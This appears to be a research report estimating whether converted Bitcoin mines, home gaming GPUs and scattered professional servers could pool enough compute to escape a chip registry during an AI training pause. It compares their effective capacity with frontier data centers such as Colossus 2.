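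Payment can bring GPUs together again, though. Borecraft's *AI cryptomining network’s 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* reports an estimate of the hardware mining Pearl, a newer cryptocurrency whose miners multiply matrices, the same kind of arithmetic that training uses. If the estimate is right and the cards are equivalent to RTX 3090s, they could do the work of about 11,000 H100s at 20% utilization. An RTX 3090 also has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to meet Pluralis's minimum. According to the same report, GPU rental prices jumped by 38%, so some of Pearl's hardware may be rented data-center chips.

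## Bitcoin mining sites that became AI data centers

Bitcoin's mining machines, unlike Ethereum's graphics cards, can't do the arithmetic that AI training needs. For each guess, a machine changes one number in an 80-byte summary of recent transactions and scrambles the summary twice with a function called SHA-256. The function is a fixed sequence of whole-number additions, bit shifts and simple logic, and the mining chip, an ASIC, has that sequence wired into it. The chip has no circuits for the floating-point multiplication used in training, has hardly any memory, and can't run other programs. People sometimes convert Bitcoin's hash rate into FLOP/s, but the machines perform no floating-point operations.

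A Bitcoin miner that moves into AI therefore keeps its site and gets rid of its machines. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, wrote down $266.5 million of mining assets in early 2026 (Chowdhary, 2026, *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*). By the end of September it was running about half the machines it had in January. The company blamed the write-down on weak Bitcoin prices, but the machines also had no second use to support their value, even at a company with AI customers.

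### What miners can reuse

A miner's most valuable asset is permission to draw a lot of electricity. Sandmark's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Deals Top $100bn, Filling Void Left by Mining Revenue* notes that miners spent years securing power, land and grid connections, which AI companies now want. New connections are getting harder to obtain. *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) reports that Alexandre Schmidt of the investment firm CoinShares said major US grids were reviewing how they grant permits and in some cases setting limits.

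Much of the rest of a mining site needs replacing. A mine can shut down whenever electricity gets expensive, and grid operators pay miners to do so. Riot Platforms, a large miner in Texas, earned $24.7 million in credits for cutting its power use in the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth of its mining revenue. AI tenants, however, typically require power 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of interruption a year. According to Bizouati-Kennedy, they also need cooling for densely packed chips, steadier power and more than one fiber connection, which mines usually lack. The owner also has to install backup power, and someone has to buy the GPUs and the network that links them.

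Epoch AI cites figures from IREN, another large miner, that put mining-site infrastructure at $750,000 per megawatt. Filling that megawatt with mining machines cost another $1.3 million, at the ASIC price and efficiency IREN assumed. Excluding chips, converting a mine into an AI site costs $3 million to $4 million per megawatt and building one from scratch costs $10 million to $12 million, according to estimates by the investment firm VanEck that Bizouati-Kennedy reports.

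The GPUs cost far more than the building. IREN has a $9.7 billion contract to run NVIDIA GPUs for Microsoft on 200 megawatts, and Microsoft pays 20% up front, according to MarketBeat (2025). TheEnergyMag reports that this prepayment and a $3.6 billion loan cover 96% of the cost of the GPUs, which implies that they cost about $5.8 billion, or $29 million per megawatt.

| Cost per megawatt | Bitcoin mine | Converted mine | New AI site |
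|---|---|---|---|
| Site infrastructure | $0.75 million | $3–4 million | $10–12 million |
| Machines | $1.3 million | about $29 million | about $29 million |
| Total | about $2 million | about $32–33 million | about $39–41 million |

Reusing a mine saves roughly a fifth of the total cost. The time saved may be the larger benefit, although conversion times vary a lot. Blockspace reported that Riot planned to fit out 25 megawatts for the chipmaker AMD in an existing building between January and May 2026, at $3.6 million per megawatt. Larger projects involve new buildings and take longer. IREN signed with Microsoft in November 2025, had handed over the first of four 50-megawatt halls by August 2026, and expected to deliver the last two by the end of the year. Under most of the leases that other miners signed in the summer of 2026, power delivery starts 9 to 18 months after signing and finishes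 in 2028.

### The main conversions

Core Scientific has gone further than most. Its main business is now colocation, renting out powered and cooled space to customers who bring their own chips. Colocation supplied 92% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, according to *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026). So far all of that space goes to CoreWeave, the former Ethereum miner. Core Scientific (2026) put its leases at more than $24 billion, including more than $14 billion from AMD, which leaves about $10 billion from CoreWeave. The company expects to stop mining by the end of December.

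IREN buys GPUs itself and sells computing time. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it earned about $200 million from this AI cloud and $28 million from mining. It also has a $3.5 billion contract with NVIDIA and was aiming for 150,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

Riot came to AI later but signed the largest lease of the group. On November 4, 2026, it announced that an unnamed "frontier AI lab" would rent 910 megawatts at its site in Corsicana, Texas, for 15 years, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026). The same lab had already rented 191 megawatts at Riot's Rockdale site for 20 years, in a deal that Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease at Rockdale Campus* describes. Bloomberg identified the Rockdale tenant as Anthropic, according to Channel Insider's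 *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* (2026). If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic is also the tenant at Corsicana.

| Owner | Tenant | Megawatts | Contract value | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 | about $10 billion | 485 megawatts earning rent |
| Core Scientific | AMD | 530 | over $14 billion | First delivery due in early to mid-2027 |
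| IREN | Microsoft | 200 | $9.7 billion | Partly delivered, rest due by year-end |
| TeraWulf | Anthropic | 401 | $19 billion | First delivery due in late 2027 |
| Riot | Reportedly Anthropic | 191 | $9.1 billion | To be delivered in phases |
| Riot | Same lab as above | 910 | $28 billion | Due September 2027 to July 2028 |

Other miners have signed deals of similar size. Cipher Digital, formerly Cipher Mining, has a $9.1 billion contract and received its first AI rent in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). CleanSpark signed a $6.6 billion lease in Georgia, and Bitdeer signed a $4.7 billion one through a Norwegian subsidiary. Galaxy, an investment firm, bought the Helios mine in Texas in 2022 and later leased it to CoreWeave. Hut 8 had contracts worth $26.6 billion by July 2026. Applied Digital,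 which used to host miners' machines, had the most, at $36.2 billion, according to Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026).

According to the research firm Bernstein, cited in that article, former Bitcoin miners had signed more than 20 deals by late July, covering about 7.5 gigawatts and worth over $150 billion. Riot's two leases with the AI lab came afterward and bring the total to roughly 9 gigawatts, once the electricity for cooling is included.

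The AI contracts cover half to two-thirds as much power as all Bitcoin mining uses. Bitcoin's hash rate averaged about 903 × 10^18 guesses per second in early August. Efficient machines use 15 joules per trillion guesses, so the network needs at least 13.5 gigawatts, and about 18 if the average machine uses 20 joules. But much of the contracted power was never used for mining, and Bizouati-Kennedy reports that companies had built and switched on only about a quarter of the leased capacity. A quarter of 7.5 gigawatts is about 1.9, or 10% to 14% of the mining network's power.

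Bitcoin's hash rate has also fallen, by about 17% from its October 2025 peak. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) found that the listed miners it follows cut their hash rate by 15% in the first half of 2026, compared with 10% for the whole network. It linked much of the difference to AI conversions. Low Bitcoin prices would have shut down some machines anyway.

### Why miners switch

Bitcoin miners earn a fixed number of new coins per block, and that number halves roughly every four years. In April 2024 it fell from 6.25 to 3.125. At about 144 blocks a day, miners now share about 450 new coins a day, plus transaction fees. Each miner's share depends on its part of the total hash rate, so a miner can calculate what a machine earns per megawatt-hour of electricity.

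Take Bitmain's S21 Pro, an ASIC that uses 15 joules per trillion guesses. If the whole network ran on S21 Pros, it would use about 325,000 megawatt-hours a day at the August hash rate. Bitcoin fell to about $55,000 in late November 2026, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026). At that price, an S21 Pro earns

450 × $55,000 ÷ 325,000 ≈ $76 per megawatt-hour

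before fees. Without the 2024 halving, it would earn twice as much. The figure will rise somewhat if other miners switch off.

TheEnergyMag made a wider comparison in early September, when Bitcoin's price was higher:

| Use of the electricity | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining with an S21 Pro | $113 |
| Bitcoin mining with Bitmain's newest machine, the S23 Hyd | $179 |
| Renting space to an AI tenant (median) | $175 |
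| Zcash mining with a Z15 Pro | $586 |
| AI cloud, where the operator owns the GPUs (median) | $941 |

On these numbers, renting to an AI company brings in no more than mining with the best machines. It is still the better business, because the tenant often pays for the electricity and signs for ten years or longer. Riot's lease at Corsicana is worth about $2 million per megawatt a year, and the tenant covers nearly all the running costs. Mining revenue of $76 per megawatt-hour would come to less than $700,000 per megawatt a year, and Riot would have to pay for the electricity out of that.

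The high revenue from AI cloud services has to cover the cost of the GPUs. At $941 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt earns about $8.2 million in a year of continuous use, so $29 million of chips would take three and a half years to pay back even with no other costs. Bitdeer had the highest AI cloud revenue per megawatt-hour in TheEnergyMag's comparison, at $1,213, but its costs per megawatt-hour exceeded that.

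Zcash is a smaller cryptocurrency with its own ASICs, which are just as useless for training. Mining it paid well in September, but its price changes so quickly that revenue had fallen from over $700 per megawatt-hour in little more than a week. A few companies have stayed with mining, including American Bitcoin, which had no AI plans in its latest results, according to PRISM MarketView. But AI is now important to most large miners. Schmidt estimated in November that listed miners earned about a third of their revenue from AI hosting and could earn half by the end of the year (Daodu, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*).

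### What $30 billion of Bitcoin infrastructure amounts to

Epoch AI used Bitcoin as one guide to how large a decentralized training network could become. It multiplied the hash rate at the time by what IREN said it cost to build a mine:

943 × 10^18 guesses per second × $30 million per 10^18 ≈ $28 billion

which it rounded to $30 billion. That would pay for about one gigawatt-scale AI site, and Epoch AI estimates that such a site could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,000 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The IREN figures above give a similar answer. At $32 million to $41 million per megawatt, $30 billion buys 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts.

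This comparison of spending is good evidence that a network with no central owner can attract tens of billions of dollars of equipment, but it doesn't measure computing power that could be redirected to AI. About 63% of the $30 million goes on ASICs, which are useless for training. The remaining $11 million or so pays for sites, which total about $10.6 billion across the network, and owners would still have to rebuild much of what that money bought to use it for AI.

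The comparison understates Bitcoin's electricity use. At 15 joules per trillion guesses, the same network drew about 14 gigawatts, enough for fourteen gigawatt-scale AI sites. But filling those sites with GPUs would cost around $400 billion, and owners would have to find the chips.

People invested in Bitcoin mining because the network pays them for it. At $55,000 a coin, it pays out about $9 billion a year in new coins. Anybody who buys a machine and plugs it in gets a share automatically and can sell the coins the same day. A decentralized training network would need to offer comparable income, funded either by customers who pay for the finished model or by investors who buy its tokens. Covenant-72B and Pearl show that tokens can attract some hardware, but nobody has yet shown that they can attract $30 billion of it. Doing so would be harder during a pause, because governments could act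 against exchanges that listed the token.

### What a registry would find

Converted mines add to the capacity that a registry would cover. CoreWeave's data centers had 1.4 kilowatts of power available per GPU. At that rate, Riot's 910 megawatts at Corsicana could run about 650,000 GPUs. Even the first 5 megawatts that Riot planned to deliver to AMD could run about 3,600, far above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

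These sites are also easy to find. Their owners are mostly publicly traded companies that report megawatts, locations and delivery dates to investors every quarter. The owners have also borrowed heavily (TeraWulf had $5.7 billion of debt in early 2026), so lenders watch the construction too. Some tenants stay anonymous at first, but reporters identified Riot's within days, and a regulator could ask who they are. Governments already base rules on a site's power. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on permits for new data centers above 50 megawatts, according to Bizouati-Kennedy. Since most of the leased capacity is unfinished, a registry set up now could list many of these sites before any chips arrive.

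The cuts that TheEnergyMag reports suggest that the listed miners it follows were making about 320 × 10^18 guesses per second in mid-2026, only a little over a third of the Bitcoin network's total. The rest of the network used between 9 and 12 gigawatts. Some of that capacity belongs to large private firms that a government could find easily, but nobody knows how much is in small mines. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* says the industry grew faster than anyone collected reliable data on it, and its own survey covers major firms. Some miners in China also kept operating in secret after the country banned mining in 2021, so official counts probably miss some sites.

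These mines currently add nothing to leakage because their ASICs can't train AI models, but they could matter if AI chips were installed in them. Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts, as much as six S21 Pros, so almost any commercial mine has enough electricity for a cluster above the draft treaty's limit. A one-megawatt mine could power about 700 H100s. Its internet connection might be slow, but the chips would have fast links to one another inside the building. Several such mines could train one model together with the low-communication methods used for Covenant-72B, and each would be a far better node than a house with a gaming PC.

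The mine's owner would still need the chips. At the 2025 price of around $500,000 for sixteen, 700 H100s would cost about $22 million, perhaps ten times what the mine cost to build and equip. The owner would have to get them from the few companies that make such chips or from someone who already had them. For small mines, a pause therefore depends more on tracking data-center chips than on finding every building with a large electricity supply. Gaming cards are harder to control this way because millions of people already own them.

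## Counting home GPUs and idle professional hardware

Companies shipped 12.5 million graphics cards for desktop PCs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. His research firm counts only cards that plug into a desktop, so the figure excludes gaming laptops. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 47 million cards in the year to June 2026. Shipments were lower in earlier years, with 9.2 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25*.

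The number of cards still in use is much less certain. In December 2024 the firm expected 119 million by 2028, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024). A year later Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, forecast 152 million by 2029, and the latest forecast is 193 million by 2030. If people buy about 40 million cards a year and keep each for four years, about 160 million are in use. An estimate of 150 million seems fair, but 100 million or 200 million is also plausible. Most of the old Ethereum mining cards that still work are already in these PCs, so they add very little to the total.

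### What kind of cards people own

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware. It is the best guide to which cards people own, but it covers only users who agree to take part, and its results can change abruptly. NVIDIA's RTX 5070 was in 5.86% of the surveyed PCs in September 2026 (Murtaza, 2026, *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam*) but only 3.68% in November, a drop too fast to reflect a real change in ownership. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* notes that the September result coincided with a spike in users who had set their language to Simplified Chinese. The survey can also miss popular cards. AMD's RX 9070 XT sold well but did not appear in it for about a year, then turned up in May 2026 with a 1.33% share (Khan, 2026, *AMD's RX 9070 XT Finally Crashes Steam Survey At 1.33% Share*).

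The Steam survey is least reliable on memory, which matters most for training. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular graphics* put the share of PCs with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory at 6.8% in August 2025. The share had reached 25.90% by July 2026, which HotHardware attributed to a quirk in how Steam checks PCs. That seems right, since Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* also found more PCs with 64 gigabytes of graphics memory, which no gaming card has. The 16-gigabyte share fell by more than nine percentage points in November 2026 while the shares of individual cards barely moved, and TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug.

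The table applies the November 2026 shares from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) to 150 million PCs, except in the 32-gigabyte row. That row consists of RTX 5090s, whose share is 0.36% in an earlier table on Steam and 0.60% in Wccftech's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs Appear On Steam Hardware Survey*. The row uses 0.60% because people have bought more RTX 5090s since.

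| Graphics memory | Share of PCs | Number of PCs | Typical speed (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 52.5 million | 30 | 1.6 million |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | 31.2 million | 45 | 1.4 million |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 25.6 million | 80 | 2.1 million |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 3.5 million | 120 | 0.4 million |
| 32 GB | 0.6% | 0.9 million | 210 | 0.2 million |
| Total | 75.8% | 114 million | | 5.7 million |

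The speeds are for 16-bit numbers with sums kept in 32 bits, the usual arrangement in training. Each is a rough average for its class. Cards with 12 gigabytes, for example, range from the RTX 3060 at about 25 trillion FLOP/s to the RTX 4070 Ti at about 80 trillion. For 16-gigabyte cards the arithmetic is

25.6 million × 80 ÷ 989 ≈ 2.1 million H100-equivalents

The remaining quarter of PCs have less memory, unusual amounts in between, or no separate graphics card, and would add little.

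With 100 million PCs, the total would be 3.8 million H100-equivalents, and with 200 million it would be 7.6 million. Errors in the memory shares affect the total less. If the 16-gigabyte share were still 6.8% and the other PCs had 12-gigabyte cards, the total would fall by only about half a million. The table's figures are probably too high, because many Steam users play on laptops, whose chips are slower than the desktop cards of the same name.

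Other consumer devices are more numerous but harder to use. In Apple's computers, the processor and the graphics chip share one pool of memory, so an expensive Mac can hold a larger model than any gaming card, but it computes more slowly than a high-end card. Game consoles have reasonable graphics chips, but their makers decide which programs can run on them. There are billions of phones, but they have little memory to spare, run on batteries and overheat under steady work. None of the largest public training runs used any of these devices.

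### From owning a card to training with it

Most of those 5.7 million H100-equivalents come from cards that couldn't meet the requirements of a real run. Pluralis-8B required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which about 3% of the PCs have. Those 4.4 million cards have the combined theoretical speed of 610,000 H100s. Software that gave each card a smaller piece of the model could also use 16-gigabyte cards, raising the total to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, but smaller pieces mean more pipeline stages and therefore more delay.

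Pluralis also required 80 gigabytes of main memory. According to HardverFokusz.hu's figures, 79% of Steam PCs have either 16 or 32 gigabytes, and most of the rest probably fall short too, so this requirement would exclude nearly every home. The estimates below ignore it because a system designed for home PCs might store less in main memory, but they may be too high as a result.

Home internet connections are another obstacle. Pluralis required a download speed of 200 Mbps, but nodes also have to send data, and Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 Mbps. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might have to send and receive 113 Mbps if nodes averaged their parameters in 16-bit numbers, or 186 Mbps with 32-bit numbers. Only the averaging traffic doubles with 32-bit numbers, so it accounts for 73 Mbps of the lower figure, and the steady traffic between stages accounts for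 the other 40 Mbps.

A 60 Mbps line could therefore carry the steady traffic with 20 Mbps to spare. The averaging figure assumes that nodes send 730 million bits in ten seconds. Sending them at the spare 20 Mbps would take 37 seconds, and nodes in Pluralis-8B averaged only about once every 17 minutes, so an ordinary line might just be fast enough in theory. Avraham and colleagues tested simulated contributors at 50, 100 and 200 Mbps in both directions. Rounds of averaging failed more often at the two lower speeds, though nearly all of the data still arrived. The team chose 200 Mbps partly because real connections are less steady than simulated ones.

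Pluralis limited network delay to 80 milliseconds because longer delays slowed the training. This limit excludes most people on other continents. A signal in fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so an 80-millisecond round trip could in theory reach a node 8,000 kilometers away, but real routes take longer. Half of Pluralis's contributors had delays of 28 milliseconds or less. A worldwide pool of home cards would probably have to work as several regional pools that exchange updates less often.

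A reasonable guess is that a quarter of high-end cards have a good enough connection, since fiber is common in some countries and rare in others, and people who buy expensive cards probably buy faster connections too.

The PC also has to be on. Volunteers' desktops in BOINC were available about 60% of the time. Contributors to Pluralis-8B stayed for about three days on average and spent about seven hours of that, or a tenth, catching up. Taking a tenth off the 60% leaves a little over half the time for training. Many gaming PCs would be available less, because their owners use the card in the evening and turn the machine off at night.

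The largest unknown is how many owners would be willing to take part. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak in 2020, or roughly 0.2% of a stock of 150 million. Anderson cites participation of 5% to 10%, but only among people who have heard of volunteer computing. Interested people can also give up quickly. Of the Pluralis-8B applicants who gave up before getting in, half did so within eight minutes.

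| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory required | 24 GB | 24 GB | 16 GB |
| H100-equivalents with enough memory | 610,000 | 610,000 | 2.7 million |
| Share with a good enough connection | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of the time spent training | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of owners who join | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| H100-equivalents running at once | 50 | 770 | 80,000 |

The cautious estimate is about three times what outside contributors brought to Pluralis-8B. The middle one requires about 11,000 people with high-end cards, which a popular project could plausibly attract. The generous one requires 1.5 million people, with 900,000 of their cards running at once, more than three times the Folding@home peak. That seems unlikely unless somebody pays them. All three are theoretical speeds, before losses from low utilization and from training many copies of a model.

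These percentages are guesses, so their product is very uncertain. Willingness varies by a factor of 50 between the first and last columns, and the other filters together vary by a factor of about 33, so a better count of the world's gaming cards would do little to narrow the range.

### What it costs to run a gaming card

An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, and the rest of the PC might add 100. Running at that power day and night uses 486 kilowatt-hours a month and costs about $87 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, which few people would donate for long.

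A data center gets far more training out of the same electricity than home GPUs do. The comparison below uses NVIDIA's B200, the chip that trained Covenant-72B. It assumes 20% utilization for the 5090, like the contributors' cards in Pluralis-8B, and 40% for the B200. NVIDIA rates an eight-B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, or about 2.15 kilowatts per chip after adding a fifth for cooling.

| | RTX 5090 at home | B200 in a data center |
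|---|---|---|
| Theoretical speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 210 | 2,250 |
| Speed in training (trillion FLOP/s) | 42 | 900 |
| Electricity drawn | 675 watts | 2,150 watts |
| Electricity for 10^21 FLOP | 4,460 kWh | 660 kWh |
| Price per kWh | 18 cents | 8 cents |
| Cost of electricity for 10^21 FLOP | about $800 | about $53 |

The gaming card uses almost seven times as much electricity for the same arithmetic, and households pay more per unit of electricity. That ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because a card that spends much of its time waiting for data draws less than its full power. The cards in Pluralis-8B's middle stages were busy only 42% to 50% of the time.

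Running costs probably wouldn't stop a pooled run that has a sponsor. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would use about $800,000 of electricity on RTX 5090s, which many companies and some individuals could pay for. For unpaid volunteers, running costs mostly affect how many people join and how long they stay.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centers need the same kinds of memory chips as consumer electronics, and shortages have made graphics cards more expensive. Murtaza found the RTX 5070 selling for far more than its $550 list price, and Club386 reported that prices rose most for cards with more than 8 gigabytes of memory.

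Companies still shipped about 24 million cards in the first half of 2026, up from 21 million a year earlier. Peddie had expected the market to shrink by almost 10% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's report on the last quarter of 2025. Peddie's theory is that people rushed to buy before prices rose further. If so, some of these sales replaced later ones, and shipments may still fall.

The shortage has had a clearer effect on which cards people can buy. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 5060 And RTX 5070 See A Sudden Jump In Popularity* reported that NVIDIA was prioritizing 8-gigabyte models, and that the RTX 5060's share on Steam rose from 1.78% to 2.50% in one month. NVIDIA also brought back the 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, a card from 2021, because of demand from AI data centers, according to TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth*. So the stock of home cards is still growing,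 but much of the growth is in cards with too little memory for a run like Pluralis-8B. A longer shortage would slow the growth in cards with enough memory, even if regulators did nothing. It would also give people a reason to keep old 24-gigabyte cards in service.

### Data-center chips and how many sit idle

Data-center chips are easier to count because a few companies sell nearly all of them and report their revenue. Epoch AI's researchers split that revenue among chip models using remarks in earnings calls, then divide by estimated prices. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's data-center computing revenue rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and was another $111 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. The estimates also cover chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

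In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The difference comes from an assumed three-month delay between sale and operation, not from a count of uninstalled chips. The stock must be considerably larger by now. On paper, home cards have about a third of the speed of the data-center chips that were running a year ago.

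By the same estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. Other owners had the remaining three-quarters of the world's AI computing, but those chips should not be counted as idle. Google and Meta have large fleets, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers, who mostly use them to run models. Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction could be idle for long periods, but gives no measurement.

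Most idle chips would be no use during a pause, because they are in clusters that a registry would list. The ones that matter for leakage are in groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, such as a server in a university laboratory or a small company's machine room. Nobody seems to have counted them. If they made up 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents and were free half the time, they would provide 80,000, as much as the generous case for home cards. At 0.1% they would provide 8,000, ten times the middle case for home cards. There may be more of them, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts dedicated AI accelerators, which probably excludes workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 6000.

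Each of these chips is also more useful for training. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 30 billion parameters without splitting it between buildings. Matching the server's theoretical speed would take 38 RTX 5090s, each probably in a different house with its own internet connection. It would also mean persuading 38 owners to contribute instead of one.

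University clusters add less to this hidden stock than one might expect. A shared cluster with a few hundred H100s is far above the draft treaty's limit, so a regulator could find it through the university. Only the scattered machines owned by individual research groups would escape registration, and students are often already using those.

Rental marketplaces can bring small owners together without relying on volunteers. Owners list a server or a gaming PC, and customers pay by the hour. Such rentals may already have supplied some of the computing for Pluralis-8B, and Avraham and colleagues list an outage at a computing provider among the possible reasons for the mass departure around step 40,000. The number of machines listed is a poor measure of spare capacity, since customers may already be using many of them. Prices are a better guide, and GPU rental prices rose 38% when miners of the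 cryptocurrency Pearl wanted more hardware, which suggests that the marketplaces had no large idle reserve to meet the demand.

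## How pooled hardware compares with a frontier cluster

Only some owners of home cards and small servers would join a training run, and their hardware would work well below its rated speed. A fair comparison with a large data center has to multiply that speed by everything that reduces it:

effective capacity = nominal speed × share that joins × share of time online × utilization × efficiency

Nominal speed is the combined theoretical speed of machines with enough memory and a good enough connection. Utilization accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data. Efficiency accounts for how much less a model improves from the same arithmetic when nodes rarely exchange updates and train many copies of it. Together, these give the amount of ordinary single-cluster compute that would train an equally good model.

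### Estimates for home and professional GPUs

| | Home, low | Home, middle | Home, high | Professional, low | Professional, middle | Professional, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal speed (H100-equivalents) | 62,000 | 154,000 | 1.35 million | 16,000 | 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Share that joins | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Share of time online | 40% | 50% | 60% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Utilization | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
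| Efficiency | 55% | 45% | 30% | 75% | 50% | 40% |
| Effective capacity (FLOP/s) | 4 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^18 |
| The same in H100s at 40% utilization | 10 | 170 | 18,000 | 15 | 390 | 13,000 |

The first three rows cover home cards and use the cautious, middle and generous cases from the hardware count. Their nominal speed already includes only cards with enough memory and a good enough connection. The joining rates rise from Folding@home's share at its peak, to the share a popular project might attract, to the highest share Anderson reports. The time online allows for hours when PCs are off or catching up with the run.

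The 20% utilization in the middle case comes from the contributors' cards in Pluralis-8B. The low case uses 15% because many homes would have longer network delays than those contributors did. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports more than 30% utilization for a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 pipeline stages on single GPUs linked over the internet. Those GPUs were 80-gigabyte A100s, so 30% is generous for gaming cards.

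The pool's efficiency depends on how many copies of the model it trains. Suppose the organizers size the model for 100 days of the pool's compute at 20 tokens per parameter, and each 24-gigabyte card holds about 1.2 billion parameters, as in Pluralis-8B. In the middle case, about 5,500 cards would run at once and train a model with roughly 105 billion parameters. Each copy would take up nearly 90 cards, so the pool would have about 60 copies. By Epoch AI's rule for extra copies, the pool would need 2.2 times as much compute as a single cluster, which is an efficiency of about 45%. The same method gives about 20 copies in the low case and 550 in the high case, so efficiency falls as the pool grows.

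If the penalty grew as fast as it did when Koneputugodage and colleagues increased the number of nodes from eight to sixteen, the middle home pool would be about 10% efficient, not 45%.

The numbers for professional GPUs are less certain, because nobody has counted the chips in groups small enough to escape a registry. The three cases assume that these make up 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Their owners have more reason to refuse than gamers do, since a server with eight H100s costs around $250,000 and may hold confidential data. But there are fewer of these owners, and organizers could approach them directly. The low case assumes 1% participation, and the middle case assumes 5%, the bottom of Anderson's 5% to 10% range. The high case assumes 30%, which would probably require paying owners more than they could earn by renting the machines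 out.

A machine that is free only at night, and spends part of the night catching up, might contribute 25% of the time, while one that is free whenever nobody is at work could contribute 70%. The middle case assumes 50%.

For utilization, the low case again uses the contributors' result from Pluralis-8B, and the middle case is close to the 24% in Covenant-72B. The high case of 40% is what an ordinary data center might achieve. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* gives this some support, describing a run in which 24 nodes averaged 144,000 tokens per second and lost almost no time to communication because it all happened while the chips were computing. However, the high case would have about 4,200 eight-chip servers working at once, which nobody has tried. The efficiency estimate uses the same method as for home cards, with 30 billion parameters per server, which gives about 5, 30 and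 130 copies of the model in the low, middle and high cases.

The share of owners who join affects the result most, varying between the low and high cases by a factor of 50 for home cards and 30 for professional ones. Nominal speed varies by factors of 22 and 10, and utilization changes the result by only a factor of two. Better training software would therefore help a pool much less than a way to recruit or pay owners, unless the software also let machines with less memory and slower connections join.

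Professional hardware comes out ahead in the middle case, with twice the effective capacity of home cards on a third of the nominal speed.

### The largest data centers

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centers, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could train at about 3 × 10^20 effective FLOP/s. The estimate assumes 8-bit training at 30% utilization. The largest active network Epoch found training over the internet, the one used for Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower.

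The gap was probably much wider than that. At 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the whole of Covenant-72B would have taken six days. But the run was already under way when Epoch AI wrote about it in December, and the developers did not announce the finished model until March 10, 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published imply an average of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which makes the gap about 4,400-fold. Epoch AI may have counted theoretical speed. An average of 24.4 participants were submitting updates, each with at least eight B200s, and in 8-bit arithmetic those chips have a combined rating of

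24.4 × 8 × 4.5 × 10^15 ≈ 8.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

which is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

The largest sites have since grown about threefold. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database put Colossus 2, a site in Memphis that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 1.019 million, and the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic had 818,000. The database defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, Colossus 2 could train at

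1.475 million × 1,979 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 8.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s

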